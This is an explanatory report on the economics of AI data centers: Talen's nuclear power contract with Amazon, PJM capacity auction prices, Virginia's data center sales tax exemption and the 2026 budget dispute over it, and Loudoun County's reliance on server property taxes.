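Talen owns 90 percent of Susquehanna, a 2.5-gigawatt nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 2024 it sold Amazon a data center campus beside the plant for $650 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company*. Amazon planned to use up to 960 megawatts there and committed to buying power in 120-megawatt steps. That November, federal regulators rejected an agreement that would have allowed larger sales directly from the plant, as Utility Dive reported. Talen and Amazon then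 negotiated a bigger contract, which did not need federal approval, to deliver the power over the public grid.

Talen Energy's *Form 8-K* (2025), which includes a presentation to investors, gives the main terms. Talen will supply up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042, with options to extend. Amazon's purchases grow in stages:

| Year | Minimum (megawatts) | Maximum (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 120 | 240 |
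| 2029 | 840 | 1,200 |
| 2032 | 1,680 | 1,920 |

The rising minimums protect Talen if Amazon builds more slowly than planned, according to Power Magazine. The earlier contract let Amazon stop at 480 megawatts, and the new one removed that option.

Talen expects its contract with Amazon to bring in about $18 billion over 17 years. That works out to $63 to $76 per megawatt-hour, depending on how quickly Amazon's purchases grow. Talen Energy's *Form 10-K* for 2025 puts costs at the Susquehanna nuclear plant at about $27 per megawatt-hour, so the contract should be very profitable.

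If Amazon takes too little power, it owes Talen a "make-whole" payment, but the contract caps the amount. Talen estimates that if Amazon drew no power, the capped payment would preserve 50 to 65 percent of the extra cash flow Talen earns from the contract over selling the same power on the market. It estimates that extra cash flow at $7.00 to $8.25 a share after tax in 2032, or about $320 million to $375 million. Talen would therefore lose about $110 million to $190 million a year if Amazon withdrew completely.

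Those estimates use market prices from April 2025. If Amazon stopped buying because the whole AI industry was shrinking, Talen would probably have to resell the power for less, and the cap could leave more of the loss with Talen. Amazon's commitment is weaker than the usual promise to pay for everything a plant produces.

The contract summary in Talen's annual report does not cover termination or changes in law. Talen discloses in its risk factors that Amazon may have remedies if Talen fails to deliver, and it has posted letters of credit to Amazon to back its own obligations. Under the tariffs in Ohio and Virginia, the data center posts collateral instead. It is unclear whether a treaty that switched off AI chips would excuse Amazon from paying. A treaty that limited only training would give Amazon little reason to seek to avoid payment, because it can take the power at other sites in Pennsylvania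 and use it for inference or ordinary cloud services.

### Vistra, Constellation and on-site gas

Vistra has sold power from existing reactors on a larger scale. Amazon will buy up to 1,200 megawatts from Comanche Peak in Texas, and Meta will buy more than 2,600 megawatts from Vistra's reactors in PJM, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. Both contracts last 20 years. Part of Meta's purchase depends on uprates, which raise a reactor's output, and Vistra's chief executive expects most of that work to come after 2028. If AI demand fell before then, Vistra could try to postpone the uprates and would still have the sales from its existing capacity.

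Constellation is restarting Crane for Microsoft and also has a 20-year agreement with Meta for the output of its Clinton reactor in Illinois. The Meta agreement begins in June 2027, just after a state subsidy for Clinton ends, so Meta is in effect replacing Illinois ratepayers as the plant's financial support.

Producers that sell data centers power from existing plants have little new money at risk if the buyer leaves. But for everyone else on the grid, these contracts add a large customer without adding a power plant.

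A gas plant built on a data center site does add supply, but its owner has more to lose. In 2025 the pipeline company Williams announced that it would build gas generation for a Meta data center in Ohio under a ten-year, mostly fixed-price contract. Gas plants usually last about thirty years, so the owner must renew the contract, find another buyer or charge enough in the first ten years to recover its investment. A plant with no grid connection cannot sell its output elsewhere if the data center closes, although the owner may be able to move smaller turbines and engines to another site.

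Building the data center at an existing gas plant avoids some of this risk, but neighbors can object. Talen wanted to attract a data center to its Montour plant in Pennsylvania, but the necessary rezoning failed. Its chief executive, Mark McFarland, called this a "short-term hurdle," according to Lehmann and colleagues.

### How scarcity raises the price of everything else

Producers gain even more from data centers that buy nothing from them. Every plant that PJM selects in a capacity auction earns the same price per megawatt per day as the others in its area. For the year that began in June 2024, that price was $28.92 across most of the region. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists the prices since then:

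| Auction | Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| July 2025 | 2026/2027 | $329.17 (capped) | $16.1 billion |
| December 2025 | 2027/2028 | $333.44 (capped) | $16.4 billion |
| July 2026 | 2028/2029 | $325.00 (capped) | $16.4 billion |

Suppose a company has 10 gigawatts of capacity and earns $333 per megawatt-day instead of $100:

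10,000 megawatts × $233 × 365 days = about $850 million a year

The plants cost no more to run at the higher price, so nearly all of this is profit before tax. It is also about twice the $400 million to $475 million before tax that Talen expects the Amazon contract to add in 2032. The actual gain is smaller for a company that has already sold its capacity at a fixed price or promised its retail customers fixed rates.

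NRG Energy, another producer, earned $561 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $152 million a year earlier. EconoTimes' *NRG Energy Reports $4.68 Adjusted EPS* (2026) attributes the increase to higher capacity prices in the East and better margins in Texas. Energy prices have risen too. Wholesale power in PJM, including capacity, cost $67 billion in 2025, 54 percent more than in 2024, according to Utility Dive.

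PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the last four auctions' $63.6 billion cost to data centers, or 46 percent, according to Utility Dive. Their share fell to 38 percent in the July 2026 auction, but the price cap lowers that estimate as well as the total cost. Most of the money is for data centers that were not yet running. Expected growth in data center load accounted for $21.3 billion in the three auctions through December 2025, according to Utility Dive. Producers keep these payments whether or not the data centers open.

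In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros instead blame PJM's auction design and estimate that errors in its model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on power and data centers to the industry. Both explanations can be partly right, because when supply is this tight, a few gigawatts of extra demand raise the price a great deal, whether that demand comes from real data centers or from an error in the model.

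High prices have so far benefited the owners of existing plants but brought little new generation. The July 2026 auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded generation and left the region 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target, according to PJM (2026). Investors hesitate to build because they don't know how much data center demand will materialize or how PJM will change its rules.

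The shortage also means that a cap on frontier training might not lower capacity prices much. The five leading developers' research used about 3.3 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2025. Even if all of it had been in PJM, removing it would have closed only about half the shortfall, and the price would probably have stayed near the price cap. Research will use much more power by 2028, though only some of that will be in PJM. A halt to new data centers would threaten producers far more because the auctions reflect expected growth. If the price fell from $325 back to $28.92, the company with 10 gigawatts would lose almost $1.1 billion a year.

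Governments have already taken away some of power producers' gains. The price cap grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and saved customers $3.2 billion in the July 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. Shapiro also publicly supported Talen's sale to Amazon, so a politician can back data centers without defending power producers' profits. The agreement covers four auctions, the last due in December 2026, and also sets a minimum price that protects producers during that period if demand is lower than expected.

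Further changes could cost producers more. The market monitor wants new data centers to bring their own generation or have PJM buy power for them separately under 15-year contracts, according to BTW Media. Utility Dive reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect reforms that lower capacity prices.

Some buyers nevertheless expect capacity to stay expensive. In November 2026, Talen sold an unnamed buyer 750 megawatts of capacity from a gas plant for about $100 million a year over seven years, starting in 2029 (Talen Energy, *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement*, 2026). That is about $365 per megawatt-day, 12 percent above the latest capped price.

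### What share prices show

Talen Energy's enterprise value, which counts debt as well as shares, rose from $4.5 billion to $12.5 billion during 2024 and reached $23.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to a company shareholder letter. Talen bought two large gas plants in 2025, which explains part of that year's increase. Most of the rest probably reflects higher expected power prices and the Amazon contract.

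Investors have repeatedly doubted that the demand will last. Power producers' shares fell steeply on January 27, 2025, on news that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model cheaply, which suggested that AI might need less computing, and so less electricity. AI companies kept buying more computing, and investors who sold Talen shares that day missed most of their gains for the year.

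The sell-off of autumn 2026 was more gradual. Constellation's results lifted power shares on November 9, but the equipment maker GE Vernova fell 6 percent the next day (Moadel 2026, *GE Vernova Declines 6% as AI Power Stocks Give Back Monday's Rally*). On November 17, Constellation lost more than 3.5 percent while traders waited for Nvidia's earnings and Anthropic's stock market debut (Morningstar 2026, *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts*). It fell another 4 percent on November 20 (Moadel 2026, *NuScale Power Sinks 9% as AI Power Sell-Off Hits Nuclear Stocks*). By November 25 the stock had closed at $235.28, its lowest price in a year (24/7 Wall St. 2026, *Constellation Energy Falls to $235.28, Undercutting Its Prior Annual Low*).

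Talen's shares held up better than Constellation's and were at $380.78 on December 4, near the top of their range for the previous month, according to Earnings Feed's *TLN*. Both companies own reactors, sell into PJM and have contracts with technology companies, so doubts about AI cannot explain the whole difference. Talen's new capacity sale may have helped, and investors may have had other reasons to sell Constellation.

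Talen's shares ranged from $316 to $398 that month. The difference, $82 a share, equals at least ten years of the extra cash Talen expects from the Amazon contract at full volume. The contract had not changed, so investors were mostly revising their views of long-term power prices or reacting to the wider market.

Share prices are good evidence that investors think these companies' prospects depend heavily on AI, but they are a poor guide to what a cap would cost. Investors in January 2025 were reacting to cheaper training, which can increase the use of AI, while a cap would restrict training without making it cheaper. A single day's fall also can't separate the value of training from that of inference, or show whether investors overreacted.

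### Who pays if demand falls

| Arrangement | If the buyer needs less power | If market prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Long contract with an existing plant | The buyer pays up to the limit in the contract, and the producer bears the rest | The buyer overpays until the contract ends |
| Energy sold at market prices | The producer loses sales or accepts a lower price | The producer |
| Capacity already sold at auction | Other power customers, who have paid for demand that never came | Other power customers, through May 2029 |
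| Gas plant on a data center site | The buyer during the contract, then the owner and its lenders | The buyer during the contract, then the owner if it can sell to the grid |

Long contracts reduce a producer's risk, but Talen uses the steadier income to take on new risk. In what it calls the "Talen flywheel", it sells a plant's output under a long contract, borrows to buy more plants, and looks for contracts for those. In January 2026 it agreed to pay $3.45 billion for three gas plants in Ohio and Indiana, including $2.55 billion in cash that it expected to borrow. The price is about $1,400 per kilowatt, as much per kilowatt as Entergy originally expected to spend on new plants for Meta. If power stops being scarce before Talen has sold most of the three plants' output in advance, it will have overpaid, and its shareholders will bear the first losses.

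Lenders would be next to bear the demand risk. Talen went through bankruptcy in 2022 and 2023, after swings in power prices forced it to post very large amounts of collateral. In its annual report, Talen warns that the expected growth in demand from data centers and other users "may not actually occur or be sustained."

If AI slumped, other customers in PJM would eventually benefit from cheaper capacity and energy, while customers in Louisiana could end up paying for plants that Meta no longer needed. A large factory in PJM could save a substantial amount. An energy company executive quoted by Utility Dive said the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer there is likely to rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. So households and manufacturers in PJM have a financial reason to support limiting new data centers, while power producers would oppose such limits.

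## State tax exemptions: Virginia and the states that followed

Most states try to attract data centers by exempting their computers from sales tax. Each purchase adds to the lost revenue, so a state government can gain much less from the industry's growth than power companies or its own counties do. In 2026, a dispute over this cost held up Virginia's budget for months.

### Why the cost keeps growing

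Stores collect sales tax from their customers. Use tax applies to goods brought in from another state, so a company that orders servers from out of state owes its home state tax at the same rate. A sales and use tax exemption frees a data center from both taxes.

In Loudoun County, Virginia, the combined sales tax rate is 6 percent, of which 4.3 points go to the state and the rest to the county and its region. A data center that installs $1 billion of equipment there saves $60 million, and saves again each time it replaces the equipment. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), gives five years as the usual replacement cycle. At that pace and at constant prices, the owner has saved $180 million by year ten without adding a building. According to Walczak's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (2026), the most advanced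 data centers replace their servers within three years, which would raise the savings by year ten to $240 million.

Legislators set the size of a grant in the budget, but the cost of an exemption depends on what companies buy. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) found that no state limited how much one company could save or how much revenue the state could forgo in a year.

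### Virginia's forecasts

Virginia's first exemption, in 2008, was meant for Mecklenburg County, which was competing with North Carolina for an Apple data center and lost, according to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026). The legislature adopted a statewide exemption in 2010. To qualify, a company must usually invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. The investment and job requirements are lower in poor areas.

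The early forecasts come from The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). The later figures are what companies reported saving, including the local and regional shares of the tax:

| Fiscal year | Tax forgone | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $2.1 million | Forecast |
| 2021 | $56.6 million | Forecast made in 2016 |
| 2023 | $928.6 million | Companies' reports |
| 2024 | $1.29 billion | Companies' reports |
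| 2025 | $1.94 billion | Companies' reports |

The Commonwealth Institute, which wants the state to collect more from data centers, points out that the last figure is 900 times the first. That comparison is a little unfair because the 2008 law applied to very few places. The 2016 forecast is a better test, and it was also far too low. A later state evaluation put the cost for fiscal 2021 through 2023 at $1.7 billion, which averages about ten times the 2021 forecast per year. The state also had trouble measuring costs after the fact. It first reported $81 million for fiscal 2022 and then, after changing its method, $411 million.

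Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gives a lower figure of $1.6 billion for the same fiscal year, 2025, probably because it counts only the state's share. Uptime Institute (2026) describes $1.6 billion as a one-year increase of 118 percent, which matches the $733 million of state tax in Virginia's accounts for 2024.

In fiscal 2025, 56 companies used the exemption to buy $33.2 billion of equipment and software, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). These companies employed 9,395 people in Virginia, and the exemption was worth about $207,000 per job that year. New jobs paid an average of nearly $120,000. Five companies received 82 percent of the benefit in 2023.

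### The 2026 budget dispute

Democrats controlled both chambers of Virginia's legislature, but the chambers disagreed about the exemption. The Senate, led on this issue by its finance chair, Louise Lucas, proposed ending it on January 1, 2027, eight and a half years early. Senators expected this to raise more than $1.9 billion for the state and localities by mid-2028. Eighteen months of sales tax at the 2025 rate of purchases would come to $2.9 billion, so the estimate apparently allowed for companies buying less in Virginia. The House of Delegates wanted to keep the exemption through 2035 and require participating data centers to meet clean energy standards.

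The regular session ended in March without a budget. By June the House had dropped its environmental standards and proposed a commission on data centers instead, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*. Senate leaders still wanted to end the exemption. Negotiators reached a deal around June 22, according to Aton's *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (2026). The budget became law a week later, just before a deadline after which the state government could have shut down.

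Virginia kept its data center tax exemption intact. In exchange, data centers must pay a new tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028. The state may keep at most $600 million a year and must return the rest to qualifying data centers. Companies that generate their own power also owe the tax, so they can't avoid it by building a gas plant on site (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*).

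For a 100-megawatt data center running at 85 percent of capacity, the yearly tax before any refund is:

100,000 kilowatts × 85% × 8,760 hours × $0.011 = about $8.2 million

The electricity tax adds roughly a seventh to the $62 million yearly power bill in the earlier Dominion example, but that is much less than an AI data center saves through the exemption. A 100-megawatt site can power about 90,000 H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each. They would cost $2.8 billion at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, and the exemption would save the owner $170 million. Spread over a five-year replacement cycle, that is $34 million a year, about four times the electricity tax.

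Collections would reach the $600 million limit if data centers used 54.5 terawatt-hours a year. JLARC put data center load in Virginia at about 5,050 megawatts in 2024. At 85 percent use, that load would yield around $414 million a year. Another 4,400 megawatts were under construction or in earlier stages of development, so collections could well reach the limit before the tax expires. Beyond that point, the tax gives the state no reason to want more load, and a small drop in load would not reduce its revenue from the tax.

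### What the state gets back

Most of the jobs that data centers bring to Virginia come from construction. JLARC reported that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers once it is running, half of them contractors. About 1,500 people work on the site at the peak of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months per building. A study commissioned by JLARC credited the industry with 74,000 jobs, about 1 percent of employment in the state, including 59,000 from construction and related spending. JLARC concluded that the industry would have to keep growing to maintain these benefits.

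These totals come from a model that adds jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. By this method, each $1 million of exemption supports 84 jobs, compared with 58 for Virginia's average incentive. Studies of what happens after data centers open find smaller effects. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that Georgia Tech researchers found employment rose about 3.5 percent, less than might be expected from such a large investment. A Brookings study found that jobs increased but wages did not.

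The auditors estimated in 2024 that the state recovered 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar of tax it gave up, slightly more than the 41 cents for the average incentive. In November 2026 their staff lowered the estimate to 22 cents. Over the five fiscal years through 2025, the exemption saved companies an average of $811.5 million a year in tax, while the activity it attracted brought the state $179.4 million a year, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026).

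It is unclear why the estimate fell by more than half. The auditors may have lowered their estimate of how much investment the exemption attracts. A shift in spending from construction to equipment doesn't explain the drop, because equipment, most of which comes from out of state, made up about 68 percent of data center investment both in the years before the 2024 study and in fiscal 2025.

Even at 22 cents, Virginia would not gain 78 cents for every dollar of exemption it ended. It would collect sales tax only on the equipment that companies still bought for use in Virginia, and it would lose the other taxes on activity that went elsewhere. Per dollar now exempted:

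Gain from ending the exemption = share of purchases that would stay − state revenue the exemption brings back

In 2019 the auditors estimated that 90 percent of the investment would not have come without the exemption. At that rate, only 10 percent of purchases would stay if the state ended it. If the state gets back 48 cents for each dollar it exempts, it would give up those 48 cents and collect 10 cents in tax, a net loss of 38 cents. If it gets back 22 cents, it would come out ahead as long as more than 22 percent of purchases stayed.

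In the first years, the share that stayed would probably be well above that. An owner with a finished building and a power connection is unlikely to abandon them over a 6 percent tax on new servers, especially when new connections take years to get. The losses would come later, as companies chose other states for new campuses. The 90 percent estimate is also old, and JLARC acknowledged in 2024 that no one can determine the exemption's influence precisely. Companies told the auditors that the exemption was a key consideration, but they had a financial interest in saying so.

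### Subsidy or ordinary tax treatment

LeRoy and Tarczynska work for Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks subsidies to companies. They want states to cancel the exemptions and call them "absolutely unnecessary" for some of the world's most valuable corporations. Their best evidence is that exemptions are hard to budget for. Texas forecast in early 2023 that its exemptions would cost $130 million in fiscal 2025. Less than two years later, it raised that forecast to $1 billion. In Illinois, the cost rose from $10 million in 2020 to $371 million in 2023.

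LeRoy and Tarczynska also found that 12 of the 32 states with such programs did not publish even a total cost. The group later raised that count to at least 14, according to Hong. Illinois stopped publishing a yearly figure after fiscal 2023, while the number of approved projects kept growing. Secrecy and bad forecasts are good reasons to cap an exemption and report its cost, but they don't show that companies would have built in the same places without it.

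Walczak, writing for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects to calling the exemptions subsidies. Walczak argues that a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, and that servers are production equipment, like a factory's machines. If a state taxes both the servers and the goods that businesses use them to produce, consumers pay tax on top of tax. Walczak gives the example of groceries, which many states exempt. A tax on servers would raise the cost of the systems that farms, food factories and supermarkets use, and part of that increase would end up in food prices.

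States already follow this principle for manufacturers. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 automatically exempt manufacturing equipment, while only New York and West Virginia do the same for all data centers. Texas's exemption for property used in manufacturing causes little controversy, though it costs the state $11.5 billion a year, more than ten times as much as its data center exemptions.

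One objection is that states often don't tax what data centers produce. If a search engine is free to its users and the state exempts its servers, the state collects no sales tax on either the searches or the servers. Walczak replies that free consumer services make up, by a rough estimate, only about 15 percent of data centers' output, and that taxing all servers to reach those services would also tax the servers used for everything else.

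Walczak's argument about how to design a sales tax is persuasive, but Virginia offered its exemption in return for investment and jobs, so legislators can reasonably ask whether the state got enough of either. If the exemption is normal tax treatment, the state should offer it to small data centers as well.

The industry's argument is more about stability. Companies unanimously told JLARC that letting the exemption expire would hurt Virginia's ability to attract and keep data centers. They usually compare costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a site. Virginia's exemption lasts until 2035, and companies that invest and hire more can extend it to 2040 or 2050. Many owners built their data centers expecting replacement servers to stay untaxed. During the budget dispute, the industry warned that ending the exemption early could halt investment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists'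 *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*.

That is a good reason for a state to keep promises it has already made, but the state doesn't have to offer the same terms to future data centers. Keeping those promises is difficult for a finance committee because most of the revenue it could raise quickly would come from existing data centers. Washington State ended its exemption for replacement servers in July 2026 but kept one for new data centers. The change raises revenue from owners who cannot easily move, as investors fear states will do.

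California offers some evidence that taxes affect where companies build. It taxes data center equipment in full, and according to figures cited by Walczak, it has 11.7 percent of the existing data centers in the seven leading states but only 3.7 percent of the planned ones. Building there is expensive for other reasons too, so the tax probably explains only part of the difference.

### Texas, Ohio and Illinois in 2026

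By 2024, 34 states had a sales tax exemption for data centers, including every state that borders Virginia. Competition among them made it risky for any one state to end its exemption. In 2026 several large states pulled back within a few months of each other, which lowered that risk.

| | Texas | Ohio | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirements | $200 million and 20 jobs; $500 million and 40 jobs for the local exemption too | Investment and payroll minimums, with approval by a state board | $250 million and 20 jobs |
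| Duration | 10 to 20 years | Set in each agreement | Up to 20 years |
| Latest yearly cost in the sources above | $1 billion (2025) | $127 million (2025) | $371 million (2023) |
| Change in 2026 | Governor proposed ending the exemption | No new applications after May | No new agreements from July |

Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, announced Ohio's pause on new exemptions while the state studied the effects of data centers. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, acted after the legislature failed to. Under both pauses, owners of approved projects can keep buying untaxed servers, so the cost to the two states may keep rising even if they approve no more data centers. The pauses also give companies that already have an exemption an advantage over newcomers, who must pay the full tax. Existing owners may therefore oppose repeal much more strongly than a pause.

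Texas has more revenue at stake, as its comptroller expected the exemptions to cost $1.7 billion in 2030 alone. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, proposed ending them, The Commonwealth Institute reported in August. Arizona has stopped granting new exemptions, and Harpel (2026) lists North Carolina among the states considering a phaseout or revision.

In Washington State, legislative auditors found that a tax exemption for data centers in three urban counties had saved companies an estimated $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026. The companies reported adding 53 jobs with family-supporting wages, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). The tax savings equal $800,000 per permanent job, though the projects also supported nearly 300 temporary construction jobs and increased property tax payments.

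### When the state pays and the county collects

The Virginia Department of Taxation published estimates by the state's economic development agency of the taxes that investments from fiscal 2024 and 2025 would generate over five years. They can be compared with the tax exempted on those investments, divided here according to the 4.3 percent state rate:

| | State | Counties, cities and regions |
|---|---|---|
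| Estimated tax revenue | $1.72 billion | $3.63 billion |
| Sales tax exempted | About $2.36 billion | About $0.88 billion |

The agency estimates that Virginia's state and local governments together receive $1.70 for each dollar exempted, but that the state alone receives about 73 cents. The state figure is far more than the auditors' 22 cents, partly because the agency credits the exemption with all the jobs and investment at participating companies. The agency also relied on unverified data from the companies. Neither problem changes the basic pattern that local governments benefit more than the state, because states collect income and sales taxes mainly from workers, and data centers employ few people. Counties tax the buildings and, in Virginia, the computers.

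Loudoun County expects about $1.3 billion from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). None of that money goes into the state budget that Lucas was trying to balance. A county official and a state senator from the same party can therefore disagree about whether the same data center brings in enough revenue to cover its public costs.

State officials also disagree with one another. The economic development agency, whose job is to attract investment, asked legislators for "competitive, predictable policies." The Senate's finance committee saw a potential source of money for public employees' pay, health care and child care. A legislative subcommittee must recommend by December 15, 2026, whether to change the exemption and how else the state could raise money from the industry.

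A halt to new data centers would hurt Virginia because most of the jobs come from construction. A limit on chip production that let construction continue would matter less to the state than to its counties, since the state exempts the chips from sales tax. If Virginia ended the exemption, it would collect 4.3 percent of what data centers spend on equipment, or about $1.4 billion a year at the 2025 level, and its budget would come to depend on companies continuing to buy new chips.

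## Loudoun County and other places that live on data center taxes

Loudoun County, in the suburbs northwest of Washington, D.C., levies an annual tax on the servers that Virginia exempts from sales tax. The county has more than 250 data centers, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). It expects to collect $1.3 billion from them this year, or almost $3,000 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents.

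### What the taxes pay for

Data centers came to Loudoun County when it badly needed money. AOL moved its headquarters there in the 1990s, other internet companies followed, and the population nearly doubled in ten years. Robert Wertz, the county's chief tax assessor, recalled in Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) that Loudoun was gaining about 1,000 people a month. The county had to educate the new residents' children, and data centers added taxable property without adding students.

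Data centers supplied 38 percent of the county's general fund revenue when the county administrator proposed the fiscal 2026 budget, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. They account for 45 percent of local taxes in fiscal 2027, which began in July 2026, according to *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a summary of county figures by the local group Loudoun Coalition. The two shares are not directly comparable because a general fund usually also includes other money, such as fees and state aid.

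The county's dependence is clearer in its revenue growth. According to the same summary, data center taxes are rising 14 percent this year and account for 69 percent of all new tax revenue. If the total is $1.3 billion, the increase is about $160 million. The county raised its payment to its schools by $105 million, the full amount the school board requested, and the growth in data center taxes more than covered that increase.

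Loudoun's FY2027 budget totals $5.4 billion, including $2.1 billion to run the schools, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. It adds 188 county jobs, puts $29 million into affordable housing and raises sheriff's deputies' pay by an average of 8.75 percent. County departments' spending grew by an average of 10 percent a year over the last five budgets, up from 8 percent over the previous five. Much of this spending is hard to reverse because salaries continue when tax revenue falls.

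Loudoun homeowners pay $0.805 per $100 of assessed value. Marketplace reports that the county has cut property taxes by about 30 percent over the past decade, which implies an earlier rate of about $1.15. On a house assessed at $800,000, the lower rate saves about $2,760 a year. But house prices rose over the same period, so families' bills fell by less than 30 percent, if they fell at all. The average homeowner's bill will rise by about $141 in 2026, even though the rate is unchanged.

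### How the county taxes a server

Companies must declare by March 1 the equipment they had in Loudoun County on January 1, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. The county then assesses each item at a percentage of its original cost, and the percentage falls as the item ages.

Until 2025, Loudoun assessed data center computers at 50 percent of cost in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. After a consultant compared these figures with market values, Wertz adopted a new schedule for 2026 of 60, 45, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, according to DMA's *Virginia Loudoun County Property Tax Updates*. The county now collects more from new servers, but their taxable value also falls faster. Factory machines lose taxable value much more slowly and are still assessed at 40 percent in the fourth year, compared with 15 percent for servers.

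The tax rate on data center equipment is $4.15 per $100, about five times the rate on buildings. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers and never replaces them. In fiscal 2025, equipment made up about 68 percent of data center investment in Virginia, so a matching building and its land would cost about $470 million. If the building keeps its value, the county collects:

| Year | Share of server cost taxed | Tax on servers | Tax on building and land |
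|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $24.9 million | $3.8 million |
| 2 | 45% | $18.7 million | $3.8 million |
| 3 | 30% | $12.5 million | $3.8 million |
| 4 | 15% | $6.2 million | $3.8 million |
| 5 | 10% | $4.2 million | $3.8 million |
| 6 and later | 5% | $2.1 million | $3.8 million |

The county's total falls from $28.7 million in the first year to $7.9 million in the fifth.

The building may not hold its value either. Virginia requires counties to value data center fixtures at cost minus depreciation when they tax them as real estate, according to Virginia State Budget's *Real Property Tax* (2026). Demand for data centers also affects assessments, which could fall in a slump. When Loudoun proposed raising its data center real estate values by about 25 percent in 2024, most of the increase came from a higher estimate of what each megawatt of capacity was worth, according to Ryan's *Virginia*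 (2024).

### If companies stop buying servers

Most owners replace servers gradually. A data center that spends $200 million a year on servers and keeps each one for five years pays a steady $13.3 million a year in equipment tax. If it stopped buying but kept its old machines, the county's revenue from that tax would fall by about a third the next year, to $8.7 million, and then to $5.4 million and $3.3 million in the following two years, when it would be a quarter of the original amount.

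Replacing servers more often raises local tax revenue. A company that replaces $1 billion of servers every three years pays an average of $18.7 million a year, 41 percent more than one that replaces them every five years. But the state loses more sales tax revenue on these more frequent purchases.

Neighboring Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) gives an idea of Loudoun's exposure. Prince William collected $293.7 million from data centers for tax year 2024, including $144.2 million from real estate and $123.9 million, or 42 percent, from computer equipment. If the same share applies in Loudoun and data centers stopped buying servers entirely, the county would lose about $190 million in the first year and $330 million a year by the second. AI servers cost far more than ordinary ones, so Loudoun's equipment share may be higher by now.

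A complete stop is unlikely, but a slowdown has already hurt the county. Loudoun overestimated its revenue one year because companies, mainly held back by problems with the power grid, upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected. The next year it forecast cautiously and collected far more than it had predicted, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. In fiscal 2018 it had also budgeted too little, expecting $154.9 million in computer equipment tax and collecting $195.2 million, as Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend* reported.

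Loudoun taxes a server based on where it is and what it cost, so the owner of a chip left idle by a cap on frontier training would owe as much as if it were in use. The owner could ask for a lower assessment, since Virginia law requires assessments to reflect fair market value. The county would lose more if a cap made companies buy fewer or cheaper chips. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let manufacturers keep making replacement chips, which could keep Loudoun's revenue roughly steady but would end most of its growth.

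### The county's steps against dependence

Loudoun created a Revenue Stabilization Fund in 2023, after staff proposed setting aside more than $70 million. Another $47.7 million in the fiscal 2026 budget would fill it, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025). Wertz told Marketplace that the fund is meant to offset "blips in the budget" caused by wrong estimates. It is probably large enough for that but too small to offset a lasting decline in revenue.

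Loudoun's capital plan may protect the county better. The county intends to spend $1.25 billion of local taxes on roads, schools and other construction over six years, up from $903 million in the plan from two years earlier. Loudoun Coalition attributes the increase to the use of "excess" data center taxes in place of new borrowing. If those taxes fell, the county could borrow for construction again and use the local taxes set aside for it, about $208 million a year, to pay teachers and deputies. That would cover the estimated loss in the first year without new servers but not in the second.

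The county has also set targets for slower spending growth. Loudoun Coalition describes the aim as a return to revenue growth led by homeowners, meaning residents would supply more of each year's increase. This has not started to happen. Taxable residential property grew by 2 percent in 2026, while commercial and industrial property, which includes data centers, grew by 31 percent.

Loudoun used to let companies build data centers in some zones without a vote by the county board. It ended that in spring 2025, and every new application now goes through a public hearing, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The board exempted 23 data centers already in development. Two supervisors later tried to bring them under the new rules, but the board delayed the vote because it feared lawsuits, FOX 5 DC reported (*Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*).

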